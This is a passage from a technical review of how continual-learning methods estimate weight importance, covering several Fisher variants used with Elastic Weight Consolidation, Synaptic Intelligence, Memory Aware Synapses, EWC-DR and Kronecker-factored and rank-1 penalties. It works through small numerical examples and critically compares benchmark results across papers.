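where ḡ_i is the gradient averaged over the whole dataset. (Most code averages the loss over a minibatch, so it squares the mean gradient and not the sum in van de Ven's formula. That changes only the scale.) Near a minimum of the loss, ḡ_i is close to zero, and every importance comes out at about 1/b of its proper value. A larger λ can compensate for that. It cannot correct the importance of a weight whose average gradient is still well above zero, because the second term does not shrink as b grows.

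*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) still describes this practice as a common error in EWC code. Its experiments square each example's gradient separately but use the true labels, so they use the empirical Fisher.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) first computed the importances from minibatch gradients after training had converged. The resulting EWC penalty was about 10,000 times smaller than the loss on the data and had no effect. The study then computed the importances at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. Those importances apply to weight values that later training changes, so a much larger λ or separate gradients for each example would have been worth trying first.

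### How much the version matters

Van de Ven ran all five versions on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, each with five tasks of two classes and a separate head for every task. The table shows final accuracy averaged over the tasks and 30 random seeds, with the best λ for each version.

| Version | Backward passes | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
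| Exact | 2 per example | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 2 per example used | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled | 1 per example | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 1 per example | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | 1 per 128 examples | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | – | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

On Split MNIST, the versions of EWC perform indistinguishably at their best settings, but the batched version needs values of λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Benzing's factor of 1/b, here 1/128, probably accounts for much of this difference. A researcher who switches library and keeps the old λ could therefore wrongly conclude that EWC does not work.

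On Split CIFAR-10, the exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points. Van de Ven calls the differences significant, but the standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77 points. If the runs are independent, the gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, which is weak evidence at best that the exact version is better. All five versions beat training without a penalty by about 14 points.

The exact computation on 500 examples added 41 seconds to training, compared with 40 for the batched version and 345 for the exact computation on all the data. Van de Ven therefore recommends saving time by computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples. The number needed will depend on the data. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 examples to come close to the true one.

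### Synaptic Intelligence: adding up contributions during training

Synaptic Intelligence avoids the separate computation after each task. Zenke and colleagues designed it to use only quantities that training already produces.

Let g_i(t) now stand for the gradient of the loss at training step t, and δ_i(t) for the change in weight i at that step. For a small step, the loss changes by about the sum of g_i(t)δ_i(t) over all the weights, so each product is one weight's share of the change. Synaptic Intelligence keeps a running total for each weight:

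$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\delta_i(t)$$

The minus sign makes the total positive for a weight whose changes lowered the loss. With exact gradients and very small steps, the totals for all the weights add up to the whole drop in loss during training.

At the end of the task, the method divides each total by the squared distance Δ_i that the weight travelled and adds the result to those from earlier tasks:

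$$\Omega_i = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

The penalty is then c Σ Ω_i(θ_i − θ*_i)², where c has the same role as λ. The small constant ξ keeps the fraction from becoming extremely large when a weight ends up close to its starting value.

The two-weight example from the previous section shows why the division is necessary. Task A's loss was 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)². Suppose training starts at (0, 11) and ends at the optimum, (1, 1). The first weight moves by 1 and the second by 10, and each lowers the loss by 5. Their totals are therefore equal, although the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight. Dividing each total by the square of the distance moved, 1 and 100 respectively, gives 5 and 0.05, the coefficients of the original loss.

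For a quadratic loss whose weights do not interact, the Synaptic Intelligence penalty with c = 1 reproduces the old loss. Zenke and colleagues contrast this with the empirical Fisher, which is zero at the minimum of such a loss. No exact relation holds for the irregular loss of a real network, because Synaptic Intelligence summarises the whole training path while the Fisher describes the end point. In practice, Zenke and colleagues found that the two importance measures were correlated, and Synaptic Intelligence performed about as well on Permuted MNIST as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had reported for EWC.

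The method requires one extra multiplication and one extra addition per weight at every step. It stores three extra numbers for each weight: the running total, the accumulated importance and the anchor, which is also the weight's value at the start of the current task.

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that relying on the path can underestimate a weight's importance when a network starts from pretrained weights. A weight already near its best value hardly moves, so its total stays small even if the task depends on it heavily. Training also fixes the importances, so they cannot adapt later to the inputs the network meets in use.

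### Memory Aware Synapses: sensitivity of the output

Aljundi and colleagues proposed to ignore the loss and ask how much the network's output would change if a weight moved slightly. For a network with output vector f(x; θ), the importance of weight i is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_n;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Computing its gradient takes one backward pass per example, whereas computing a gradient for each output separately would take one pass per output. Taking the absolute value of each example's gradient before averaging prevents gradients with opposite signs from cancelling.

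The formula does not use correct answers, so it can be computed on any unlabelled inputs, including those the network receives after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always sees the same kind of scene. Importances computed from its own footage would protect the weights needed for that scene and leave weights that matter only under other conditions free to change.

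EWC can also use unlabelled data, although Aljundi and colleagues list it as unable to. The exact and sampled versions of the Fisher need no labels because they average over the network's own predictions. Only the empirical and batched versions require labels.

Reducing the output to its squared length also loses information. Suppose a network's two outputs are 3 and 4, and raising one weight increases the first at a rate of 4 and decreases the second at a rate of 3. The squared length then changes at a rate of 2(3 × 4 − 4 × 3) = 0. The weight gets no importance from this input, even though both outputs depend on it.

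Aljundi and colleagues also argue for their measure on the grounds that after training, the loss is near a minimum and its gradients are close to zero, while the output is not at a minimum, so its gradients remain useful. Whether this holds depends on what counts as the output. If it is the vector of final probabilities, its squared length reaches a maximum of 1 when the network is certain, so the gradient vanishes there too. According to Benzing, the released code appears to use the logits, the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. Logits avoid that problem, but adding the same constant to all of them changes the importances without changing any prediction. In Benzing's tests, the two variants performed equally well.

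When the formula is applied to one layer at a time, in a network whose units output zero for negative inputs, the importance of a weight is twice the average product of the activities of the two units it connects. Computing this requires no backward pass. The formula then resembles Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which connections strengthen between cells that fire together.

### Why the three methods resemble each other

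EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses have very different motivations but often perform about equally well. Benzing explains this by showing that Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

Synaptic Intelligence keeps a running total of each weight's contribution to reducing the loss, but this total contains an error. The contribution should be calculated with the gradient over the whole dataset. Because that takes too much computation at every step, the method uses the gradient of the same minibatch that determines how the weight moves. Let g be the full gradient and σ the minibatch's random deviation from it. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the weight moves by −(g + σ). Its true contribution is g(g + σ), which averages g². Synaptic Intelligence records (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the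 variance of the noise. If the full gradient is 0.1 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the method records an average contribution of 1.01 per step instead of 0.01.

Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflated the totals, and recommended a smaller c to compensate. Benzing realised that the inflation is informative about a weight's importance, because the noise is larger for weights whose gradients differ more between examples. Near a minimum, the variance of the noise is approximately the empirical Fisher divided by the minibatch size.

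The square root comes from Adam, the optimiser in both sets of experiments. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared minibatch gradient and divides the weight's steps by √v. Synaptic Intelligence therefore adds up terms of roughly (g + σ)²/√v, and their sum is approximately proportional to v/√v = √v. Plain gradient descent doesn't divide by √v, so the total is closer to the Fisher, although it can overemphasise gradients from early in training.

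To test this, Benzing separated the two parts of the total. An unbiased version took the weight's movement from one minibatch and the gradient from another, so that the noise averaged out. A noise-only version multiplied the movement by the difference between the two gradient estimates, which is only noise. The noise-only version should have been useless according to the reasoning behind Synaptic Intelligence. The table shows average accuracy on ten Permuted MNIST tasks with a shared head and on the six tasks that Zenke and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

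| Importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Noise-only version | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Unbiased version | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Square root of the average squared gradient, √v | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The noise-only version matched or slightly beat the original. On Permuted MNIST, the noise contributed five to six times as much as the unbiased part, and the importances correlated almost perfectly with √v. On Split CIFAR, the correlation was about 0.9 for the first task and weaker for later ones. Benzing attributed the weakening to the strong penalty, which also affects how the weights move, and confirmed this by reducing the penalty's influence, which brought the correlation back to nearly 1.

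Benzing concludes that Synaptic Intelligence owes its performance to the bias and not to the sum along the path, but the accuracies support a weaker conclusion. Removing the bias lowered accuracy by only one or two points, and the unbiased version's 96.3% is still far above the 88% that Benzing obtained with equal importance for every weight.

Testing a prediction about minibatch size provides better evidence. Larger minibatches give less noisy gradients, so they should hurt Synaptic Intelligence in particular. When Benzing raised the minibatch size from 256 to 2,048, Synaptic Intelligence's accuracy fell to 96.2% on Permuted MNIST and 70.0% on Split CIFAR. An importance measure based on √v, adjusted to use the difference between two minibatch gradients, stayed at 97.1% and 74.4%.

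*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same connection between noise and importance to reinforcement learning. Weights with more variable gradients tend to drift further, so the distance a weight moved can roughly approximate its Fisher value. Ranking weights by distance is certain to match ranking them by Fisher value only if the factor linking the two is the same for every weight. The derivation also assumes that the network's behaviour barely changes over the period. Synaptic Intelligence instead divides by the squared distance. This hardly mattered in Benzing's Permuted MNIST experiments, because most weights moved so little that the constant ξ dominated the denominator.

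The link between Memory Aware Synapses and the Fisher depends on confident predictions. When one class has nearly all the probability, the squared length of the output depends almost entirely on that class. The importance of a weight is then roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of that class's log-probability, while the Fisher averages the square of the same gradient. If the gradients are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square, so the importance is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. Benzing measured correlations between the two of around 0.9 on Permuted MNIST and close to 1 on Split CIFAR.

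Taking the square root of the importances narrows the differences between them, and nothing in the derivation of EWC justifies it. In the two-weight example, importances of 10 and 0.1 become about 3.2 and 0.32, so their ratio falls from 100 to 10. With the best λ, these importances give a combined loss of 2.24 on the two tasks, compared with 2.00 for the correct importances and 3.34 for a uniform penalty. An estimate that ranks the weights correctly can evidently provide most of the benefit even if the sizes of the differences are quite wrong.

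The analysis also suggests that Synaptic Intelligence may protect some tasks too little. Its importance estimate is a total that grows with the number of training steps, so a task with a small dataset gets less protection than one with a large dataset. An easy task also gets less, because its gradients soon become small. Benzing suggested that this might be why the method did worse in another group's experiments when easy tasks came first, but did not test it.

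### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, already exists when training ends, so using it as an importance takes almost no extra computation. Benzing used its square root. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested v itself in place of the Fisher in six settings, including EWC.

At each step, Adam updates the average as

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta\, v_i + (1-\beta)\,\bar{g}_{B,i}^{\,2}$$

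where ḡ_{B,i} is the mean gradient of the current minibatch and β is usually 0.999. Like the batched Fisher, this squares after averaging. It also looks backwards. A gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has about 37% of the influence of the latest one, so v includes gradients measured at weights that the network has since left behind.

Li and colleagues compared the two on task-incremental benchmarks, averaging over five runs. Their "Fisher" is the empirical one.

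| Importance | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 99.59% | 94.55% | 75.96% |
| Adam's average, rescaled | 98.59% | 94.47% | 75.30% |
| Adam's average, not rescaled | 98.85% | 92.05% | 61.53% |
| No penalty | 95.93% | 78.17% | 61.82% |

In these results, the substitute is slightly worse than the Fisher for EWC on all three benchmarks, although Li and colleagues describe it as slightly better. It is still far better than no penalty on the two harder benchmarks. Without rescaling, the penalty had no benefit on Split CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues multiplied v by the number of examples used for the Fisher. They have no formal justification for this rule and suggest treating it as the starting point for a search over λ.

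Further tests help explain the small loss on Split CIFAR-100. Squaring the summed gradient at the end of training, with no running average, gave 75.38%, so the order of squaring and adding did little harm. Lowering β to 0.95, which bases the average on only the last few dozen steps, reduced accuracy to 72.80%. The benefit of averaging over more steps therefore seems to outweigh the harm from including outdated gradients.

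The substitute was less reliable without task labels. In the domain-incremental setting, it scored higher than the Fisher on Split MNIST (69.87% versus 65.75%) but lower on Permuted MNIST (92.32% versus 94.61%). In the class-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, it scored 29.64%, well below the Fisher's 48.25% and the 46.73% of a network with no penalty.

Computing the Fisher took about 21 minutes in total on Split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours on Permuted MNIST, while loading and rescaling Adam's average took less than a second. Van de Ven's 500-example version would also save much of that time, and it avoids a problem with Adam's average. From the second task onwards, the gradients Adam averages come from the EWC penalty as well as the new task's loss, so a weight can look important partly because the penalty was already holding it in place. Benzing avoided this by tracking the task's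 gradients separately.

Unlike any version of the Fisher, Adam's average requires no access to the training data after training. It could provide importance estimates for a pretrained model whose data is private or lost, but developers seldom publish the optimiser's state along with the weights.

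## What happens when the importance estimate is wrong

If a weight's estimated importance is too low, training on the next task overwrites it. If the estimate is too high, the penalty holds the weight in place needlessly, and the new task has one fewer weight to learn with. The earlier two-weight EWC example illustrates the damage. Task A's true importances were 10 and 0.1, task B pulled both weights from 1 towards 3, and λ was 1.

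| Importances used | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 (correct) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 (first too low) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 and 10 (second too high) | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The two importances are equal in both faulty rows, so the penalty is uniform, and no λ can bring the combined loss below 3.34, the lowest value a uniform penalty can reach. Tuning λ can correct the overall scale of the importances but not the ratios between them.

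### Confident examples almost disappear

A network that has learned its old task very well can end up with almost no protection for it. Take a model with two possible answers, a single weight and an input of 1, so that the weight is the log-odds of the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, the log-probability of that answer has gradient 1 − p, and the log-probability of the wrong one has gradient −p. The Fisher information and the empirical Fisher are therefore

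$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p), \qquad F^{\text{empirical}} = (1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.9, the Fisher value is 0.09 and the empirical Fisher value is 0.01, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. At p = 0.99, they are 0.0099 and 0.0001. So when the model learns the example better, the example's influence falls by a factor of about 9 under the Fisher and 100 under the empirical Fisher.

The small Fisher value is correct. In this model it exactly equals the second derivative of the loss, and the loss is flat around a confident answer, but only nearby. At p = 0.99 the weight is about 4.6, and moving it to 0 would reduce the model to guessing and raise the loss by 0.68. A quadratic penalty based on the Fisher estimates this increase as 0.10, and one based on the empirical Fisher estimates it as 0.001.

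Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analysed this effect in the last layer of a classifier. For the weights that feed class k, the empirical Fisher is the average of (p_k − y_k)² times the squared input, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and right, p_k is close to y_k for every class, so the Fisher is close to zero and all the output weights look unimportant.

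### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR (for "done right"), changes one line of the importance calculation. After training on a task, it multiplies the logits by −1 before converting them to probabilities, then squares the gradient of the loss for the true label as usual. This makes confident correct predictions look like confident errors, which produce large gradients. EWC-DR reverses the logits only when measuring importance, not during training or prediction.

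In the two-answer model, the reversed probability of the correct answer is 1 − p, so the importance becomes p², or 0.98 at p = 0.99. This is the squared gradient for the wrong answer. The Fisher also includes this term but multiplies it by the wrong answer's small probability, 1 − p. EWC-DR drops that factor, so its importances no longer approximate the curvature of the old loss, and the Bayesian derivation of EWC does not apply to them.

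Liu and Chang also criticise Memory Aware Synapses. When applied to logits, the method gives each class's weights an importance proportional to the absolute value of that class's logit. A class with a logit of −10 has almost no probability, and moving the logit to −8 would not matter, but the method still strongly protects that class's weights. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection.

Liu and Chang's own method, EWC-DR, can also overprotect the weights for a wrong class, because reversed probabilities concentrate on the class with the lowest logit. With three classes and logits of 5, −1 and −4, where the first class is correct, logits reversal gives the three classes' output weights importances in the ratio 1 : 0.002 : 0.91, so the class with the lowest logit gets nearly as much protection as the correct one. Liu and Chang treat a single dominant class as a rare case, and with many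 classes it probably is. When they measured importances on CIFAR-100 images of one class and reported them for five classes, the highest total for a wrong class was 27% of the correct class's under EWC-DR, compared with 71% under Memory Aware Synapses.

The main experiments were class-incremental. The table gives final accuracy on ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes of photographs, for two ways of dividing the classes. The network learned either 50 classes followed by ten groups of five, or ten groups of ten.

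| Method | 50 classes, then ten steps | Ten equal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.76% | 10.60% |
| Online EWC | 16.12% | 12.78% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 4.80% | 9.10% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 13.72% | 24.36% |
| EWC-DR | 58.94% | 35.02% |

EWC-DR's lead is very large, and its 58.94% is more than a network could score by recognising only the first 50 classes, even perfectly. The EWC scores are suspicious, though. A network that recognised only the classes in its latest task would score 5% in the first column and 10% in the second, almost exactly what EWC scored. EWC's penalty may have been too weak to have any effect.

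Liu and Chang found a smaller gain from EWC-DR with a pretrained model that answers questions about images. The model learned four tasks in sequence, including judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. Its final accuracy on that task was 52.1% with EWC, close to guessing, and 66.5% with EWC-DR. It learned the last task equally well with both methods, so EWC-DR did not improve retention by blocking new learning.

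### Giving every example the same weight

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, argues that fading importance is not limited to classifiers. For any differentiable loss, the empirical Fisher weights each old example by how steeply its loss changes with the network's output, and that slope is usually small for an example the network fits well.

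Let g_n be the gradient of example n's loss with respect to the weights, and r_n the gradient of the same loss with respect to the outputs. If the weights move by δ, the loss on that example changes by about g_n·δ. Averaging the square of this change over the old data gives the penalty with the empirical Fisher. So EWC, in this form, penalises changes in each old example's loss. Wiest proposes to penalise how far the output moves from the set of outputs that have the same loss. If loss were height on a map, EWC would count the metres climbed, and Wiest's version would count the distance from the old contour line. To a first approximation, that distance is the change in height divided by the slope, which gives the importance

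$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2 + \tau}$$

The small constant τ prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, the two-answer model gives the following importances. In the last row, p is the probability the model gives to a wrong label.

| p | Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Logits reversed | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |
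| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.01 (mislabelled) | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The constant τ, which Wiest sets to 1% of the median of ‖r_n‖², brings back some of the fading. If the median example has p = 0.99, an example at 0.999 counts half as much as it would without τ, and one at 0.9999 counts about a hundredth as much. The method therefore evens out the differences between ordinary examples but still gives little weight to those that the network fits almost perfectly.

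Most datasets contain some wrong labels, and the empirical Fisher gives the mislabelled example in the last row of the table about 10,000 times the weight of one whose label the model predicts with 99% probability. In a small two-class network with 5% of its labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after normalisation. Wiest also flipped a quarter of the training labels in a CIFAR-100 test. EWC's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7%, EWC-DR's from 59.3% to 46.0%, and the normalised version's from 59.8% to 53.2%.

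The most careful comparison used ImageNet-R, a set of images in 200 classes, divided into ten tasks of 20 classes each. The network was a pretrained vision transformer whose original weights stayed frozen while small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, were trained. Wiest rescaled every set of importances to the same average, chose λ from five fixed values using validation data, and tested each method once on each of ten class orders. EWC scored 64.2% and the normalised version 66.2%, a difference of 2.00 points (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). Unprotected training scored 28.1% and joint training 82.0%.

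For both versions, the best-performing λ was the largest Wiest tried. Either version might have done better with a stronger penalty, so the two-point gain holds for this range of λ and could be different if each version were tuned over a wider one.

On TRACE, a benchmark in which a language model learns a series of text tasks, normalisation made no clear difference (−0.11 points, interval −1.48 to 1.27). This was a poor test of the idea because EWC itself scored 57.0%, within a tenth of a point of unprotected training, so the penalty provided hardly any benefit for a better estimate to improve.

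### Why EWC-DR wins in one paper and loses in another

Wiest also tested EWC-DR, in a broader set of experiments. On ImageNet-R it scored 56.9%, below plain EWC's 59.8%. The 2.9-point gap is weak evidence that EWC-DR is worse, because it is smaller than the 3.4-point standard deviation of EWC's runs. Even so, the result is far from the 53-point advantage that Liu and Chang reported for EWC-DR.

Tuning probably explains a good part of EWC's disadvantage against EWC-DR. In Liu and Chang's measurements on CIFAR-100, the importance of the correct class's output weights totalled 0.219 under EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR, so with the same λ, EWC's penalty on those weights would be about 190 times weaker. Liu and Chang report trying values of λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR, but no such search for EWC. When Wiest tuned each method separately, EWC ended up with a λ of 333 on ImageNet-R and EWC-DR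 with 3, and EWC's disadvantage disappeared. Van de Ven likewise found that versions of the Fisher on very different scales performed about equally once each had its own λ.

Liu and Chang's method of computing the importances probably widened the gap in scale. Their pseudocode squares the combined gradient of a minibatch, as does the EWC code in PyCIL, the library they used. With 128 images in a minibatch, this shortcut can shrink EWC's importances to about 1/128 of their proper size. It shrinks EWC-DR's importances much less, because the reversed loss is far from a minimum and its gradients do not cancel in the same way.

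Liu and Chang trained their networks from random weights for about 200 passes through each task's data, long enough for the networks to become extremely confident. Training an adapter on a pretrained model may leave more examples with useful gradients.

Yet scale can't be the whole explanation. Wiest also tested image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, and again tuned λ for each method. EWC scored 9.5% on the standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, barely above the 9.2% of unprotected training. EWC-DR scored 30.8% and the normalised version 46.8%. Tuning λ did not fix EWC, which suggests that its importances were wrong relative to one another, not just in overall size. Wiest chose the λ values using the same scores the paper reports, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. The missing experiment is a wide search over λ for EWC in Liu and Chang's own set-up,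 with each example's gradient squared separately.

The two papers' results also conflict on Memory Aware Synapses, which beat EWC in nearly all of Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests but scored 18 points below it in Wiest's comparison on ImageNet-R.

### Weights that compensate for each other

Even a perfect estimate for each weight leaves out how weights act together. In the network from the start of this report, task A's loss was (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and training had ended at (1, 1). The loss forms a valley. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount moves along the floor and costs nothing, while raising both climbs the side. If the weights change by δ₁ and δ₂, the true rise in loss and the diagonal estimate are

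$$\text{true: } (\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{diagonal: } \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$$

The harmless move (+2, −2) leaves the true loss unchanged, but the diagonal estimate gives a rise of 8. The estimate for the harmful move (+1, +1) is 2, half the true rise of 4. The diagonal penalty therefore blocks a harmless move and is too weak against a harmful one. The underestimate gets worse as more weights contribute to the sum. If there are a hundred and each rises by 0.1, the true loss rises by 100, while the diagonal estimate is 1.

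Task B's loss is (w₁ − 3)². With λ = 1, diagonal EWC stops at (2, 1), where each task has a loss of 1. No other λ gives a lower total loss. A penalty that used the full matrix would let the weights move along the valley to (3, −1), where both losses are zero.

Storing the full matrix is out of the question for a large network, but it has structure that a method can exploit. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked one layer at a time. On a single example, the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i is the activity of j multiplied by the gradient at i. The interaction between any two weights in the layer is therefore a product of two numbers, one about the layer's inputs and one about its outputs. Averaging the two kinds of number separately over the data gives two small matrices, Q for the inputs and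 H for the outputs, and the penalty on a change ΔW in the layer's weights is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W^\top H\, \Delta W\, Q\right)$$

The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces a layer's full matrix with the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, Q and H. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full matrix would have 100 million entries, whereas Q and H together have 20,000. The approximation treats the inputs and the output gradients as independent and leaves out interactions between layers.

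Ritter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 versions of Permuted MNIST. With the Kronecker-factored penalty, average accuracy was still above 90% after all 50 tasks, close to joint training. At λ = 3, the network did about as well on the first task as on the latest. They found no such balance with the diagonal penalty, which did worse on both the first and the latest task at every setting they showed.

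Their last experiment used five image datasets in sequence, with a separate head for each. The table gives final accuracy on the first dataset, on the last two and on average.

| Method | MNIST (first) | Street numbers (fourth) | CIFAR-10 (fifth) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 87.27% | 77.44% | 57.61% | 77.21% |
| Diagonal, one penalty | 96.48% | 81.79% | 53.80% | 82.71% |
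| Diagonal, one per task (EWC) | 97.83% | 79.80% | 53.29% | 82.96% |
| Kronecker, one penalty | 97.17% | 85.59% | 59.11% | 85.40% |
| Kronecker, one per task | 97.85% | 85.75% | 58.78% | 85.32% |

Most of the gain came on the later datasets. The diagonal versions retained performance on the early ones but had trouble learning the last, as expected from the valley example, where the penalty blocks harmless moves. The choice between one penalty and several, the subject of Huszár's dispute with the EWC team, mattered much less here than the choice of matrix. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to fine-tuning pretrained models and also describes the Kronecker-factored form as more accurate than the diagonal one.

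### Changing the coordinates

*Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana and colleagues, 2018) keeps the diagonal penalty but changes the coordinates. In the valley example, the two parameters could be the sum w₁ + w₂ and the difference w₁ − w₂. Only the sum affects task A, so the diagonal would contain all the information about importance, and EWC would hold the sum fixed and leave the difference free.

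For a real layer, Liu and colleagues find suitable coordinates from two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. They insert a fixed rotation before the layer and another after it, and adjust the weights in between so that the network's output stays the same. They then train the adjusted weights with ordinary EWC. After each task, they merge the rotations back into the layer and compute new ones.

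In one layer of a small MNIST network, rotation raised the diagonal's share of the Fisher matrix's energy, a measure of the combined size of its entries, from 40.8% to 74.4%. Liu and colleagues then trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 followed by 5 to 9, without task labels, and rotated EWC beat the standard version at every λ they tried. A poorly tuned baseline is therefore less likely to explain this advantage than it is to explain EWC-DR's.

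### When one direction dominates

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, seem to be an extreme case of weights acting together. When an image is almost pure noise, the best prediction of the noise is close to a scaled copy of the input. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that the gradients for different images then point along nearly the same line, so the Fisher matrix has only one important direction. They assume that the network is roughly linear at these noise levels.

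In a model small enough for the full importance matrix to fit in memory, the strongest direction was typically 10 to 100 times as strong as any other. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. An error this large follows if the importance is spread over many weights that act together. With n equally important weights, the diagonal holds only n of the matrix's n² equal entries.

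Wang and colleagues therefore store the average gradient μ and a scale factor c for each task, and penalise only movement along μ:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2$$

This takes about as much memory as the diagonal. In the valley example it would be exact, with μ pointing along (1, 1). At a perfect minimum the average gradient would be zero and have no direction, so the method depends on training stopping slightly before it reaches the minimum.

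The largest test split 1,000 classes of small ImageNet pictures into 20 tasks. Most versions also used generative distillation, in which the previous model generates images of old classes and the new model learns to match its outputs on them. The scores are Fréchet Inception Distances, which measure how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Forgetting is the average rise in a task's score after the model has learned that task.

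| Method | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 69.0 | 46.2 ± 12.9 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 73.8 | 25.8 ± 9.4 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 48.5 | 15.2 ± 4.8 |
| Diagonal EWC only | 86.1 | 34.2 ± 3.6 |
| Rank-1 EWC only | 74.3 | 41.3 ± 1.8 |
| Training on all classes together | 11.7 | – |

Adding the diagonal penalty to distillation reduced forgetting but made the images worse overall, so it must have hindered the learning of new classes. Adding the rank-1 penalty reduced forgetting and improved the images overall. Without distillation, the rank-1 penalty had no clear advantage across the study's four datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solutions for different tasks then lie too far apart for any penalty centred on the old solution to help.

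These results should be treated with caution because each figure comes from three runs with large errors, and the paper gives only one penalty strength, 15,000, which may suit the rank-1 version better than the diagonal. Matrices with two to five directions did no better than the rank-1 version on the two datasets tried, but Wang and colleagues estimated them with a noisier procedure, so the result doesn't establish that one direction is enough.

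### An estimate taken at one point

All of these estimates describe the loss at the point where training on the old task ended, and later training moves the weights away from it. The original EWC paper included a test of how far the estimate can be trusted. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and added random noise to its weights while it played. They used three kinds of noise:

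- noise of the same size in every weight
- noise that was larger where the Fisher information was smaller, to imitate the changes EWC allows
- noise only in directions where the Fisher information was zero, so that the agent's output should not have changed at all.

Noise shaped by the Fisher information did less harm than uniform noise, so the estimate does carry information about which weights matter. But noise in the supposedly irrelevant directions, which should have done no harm, did as much as the noise shaped by the Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in the other games they tried, and they called the method's reliance on a single point a significant weakness.

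A weight can matter even if its Fisher value is zero, because the Fisher measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a unit switches on only when its total input is positive, and it was off for every example used in the estimate. Its incoming weights all have zero gradient, but a large enough change to one of them would switch the unit on. Or suppose an output depends on the product of two weights that are both zero. The output changes only if both weights change. The Breakout test added noise of many sizes to many weights at once, so either effect could have contributed to the result.

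Importances can also go out of date while performance on the old task stays perfect. If task A's loss is (uv − 1)² and training ends at u = v = 1, both weights have a curvature of 2. Later training could take them to u = 4 and v = 0.25, where the loss on A is still zero. The curvature is now 0.125 for u and 32 for v, so the stored importances are 16 times too high for u and 16 times too low for v. Wiest lists this as a limitation of the normalised method too, and adds that averaging over all the old examples can hide weights that matter a great deal for only a few.

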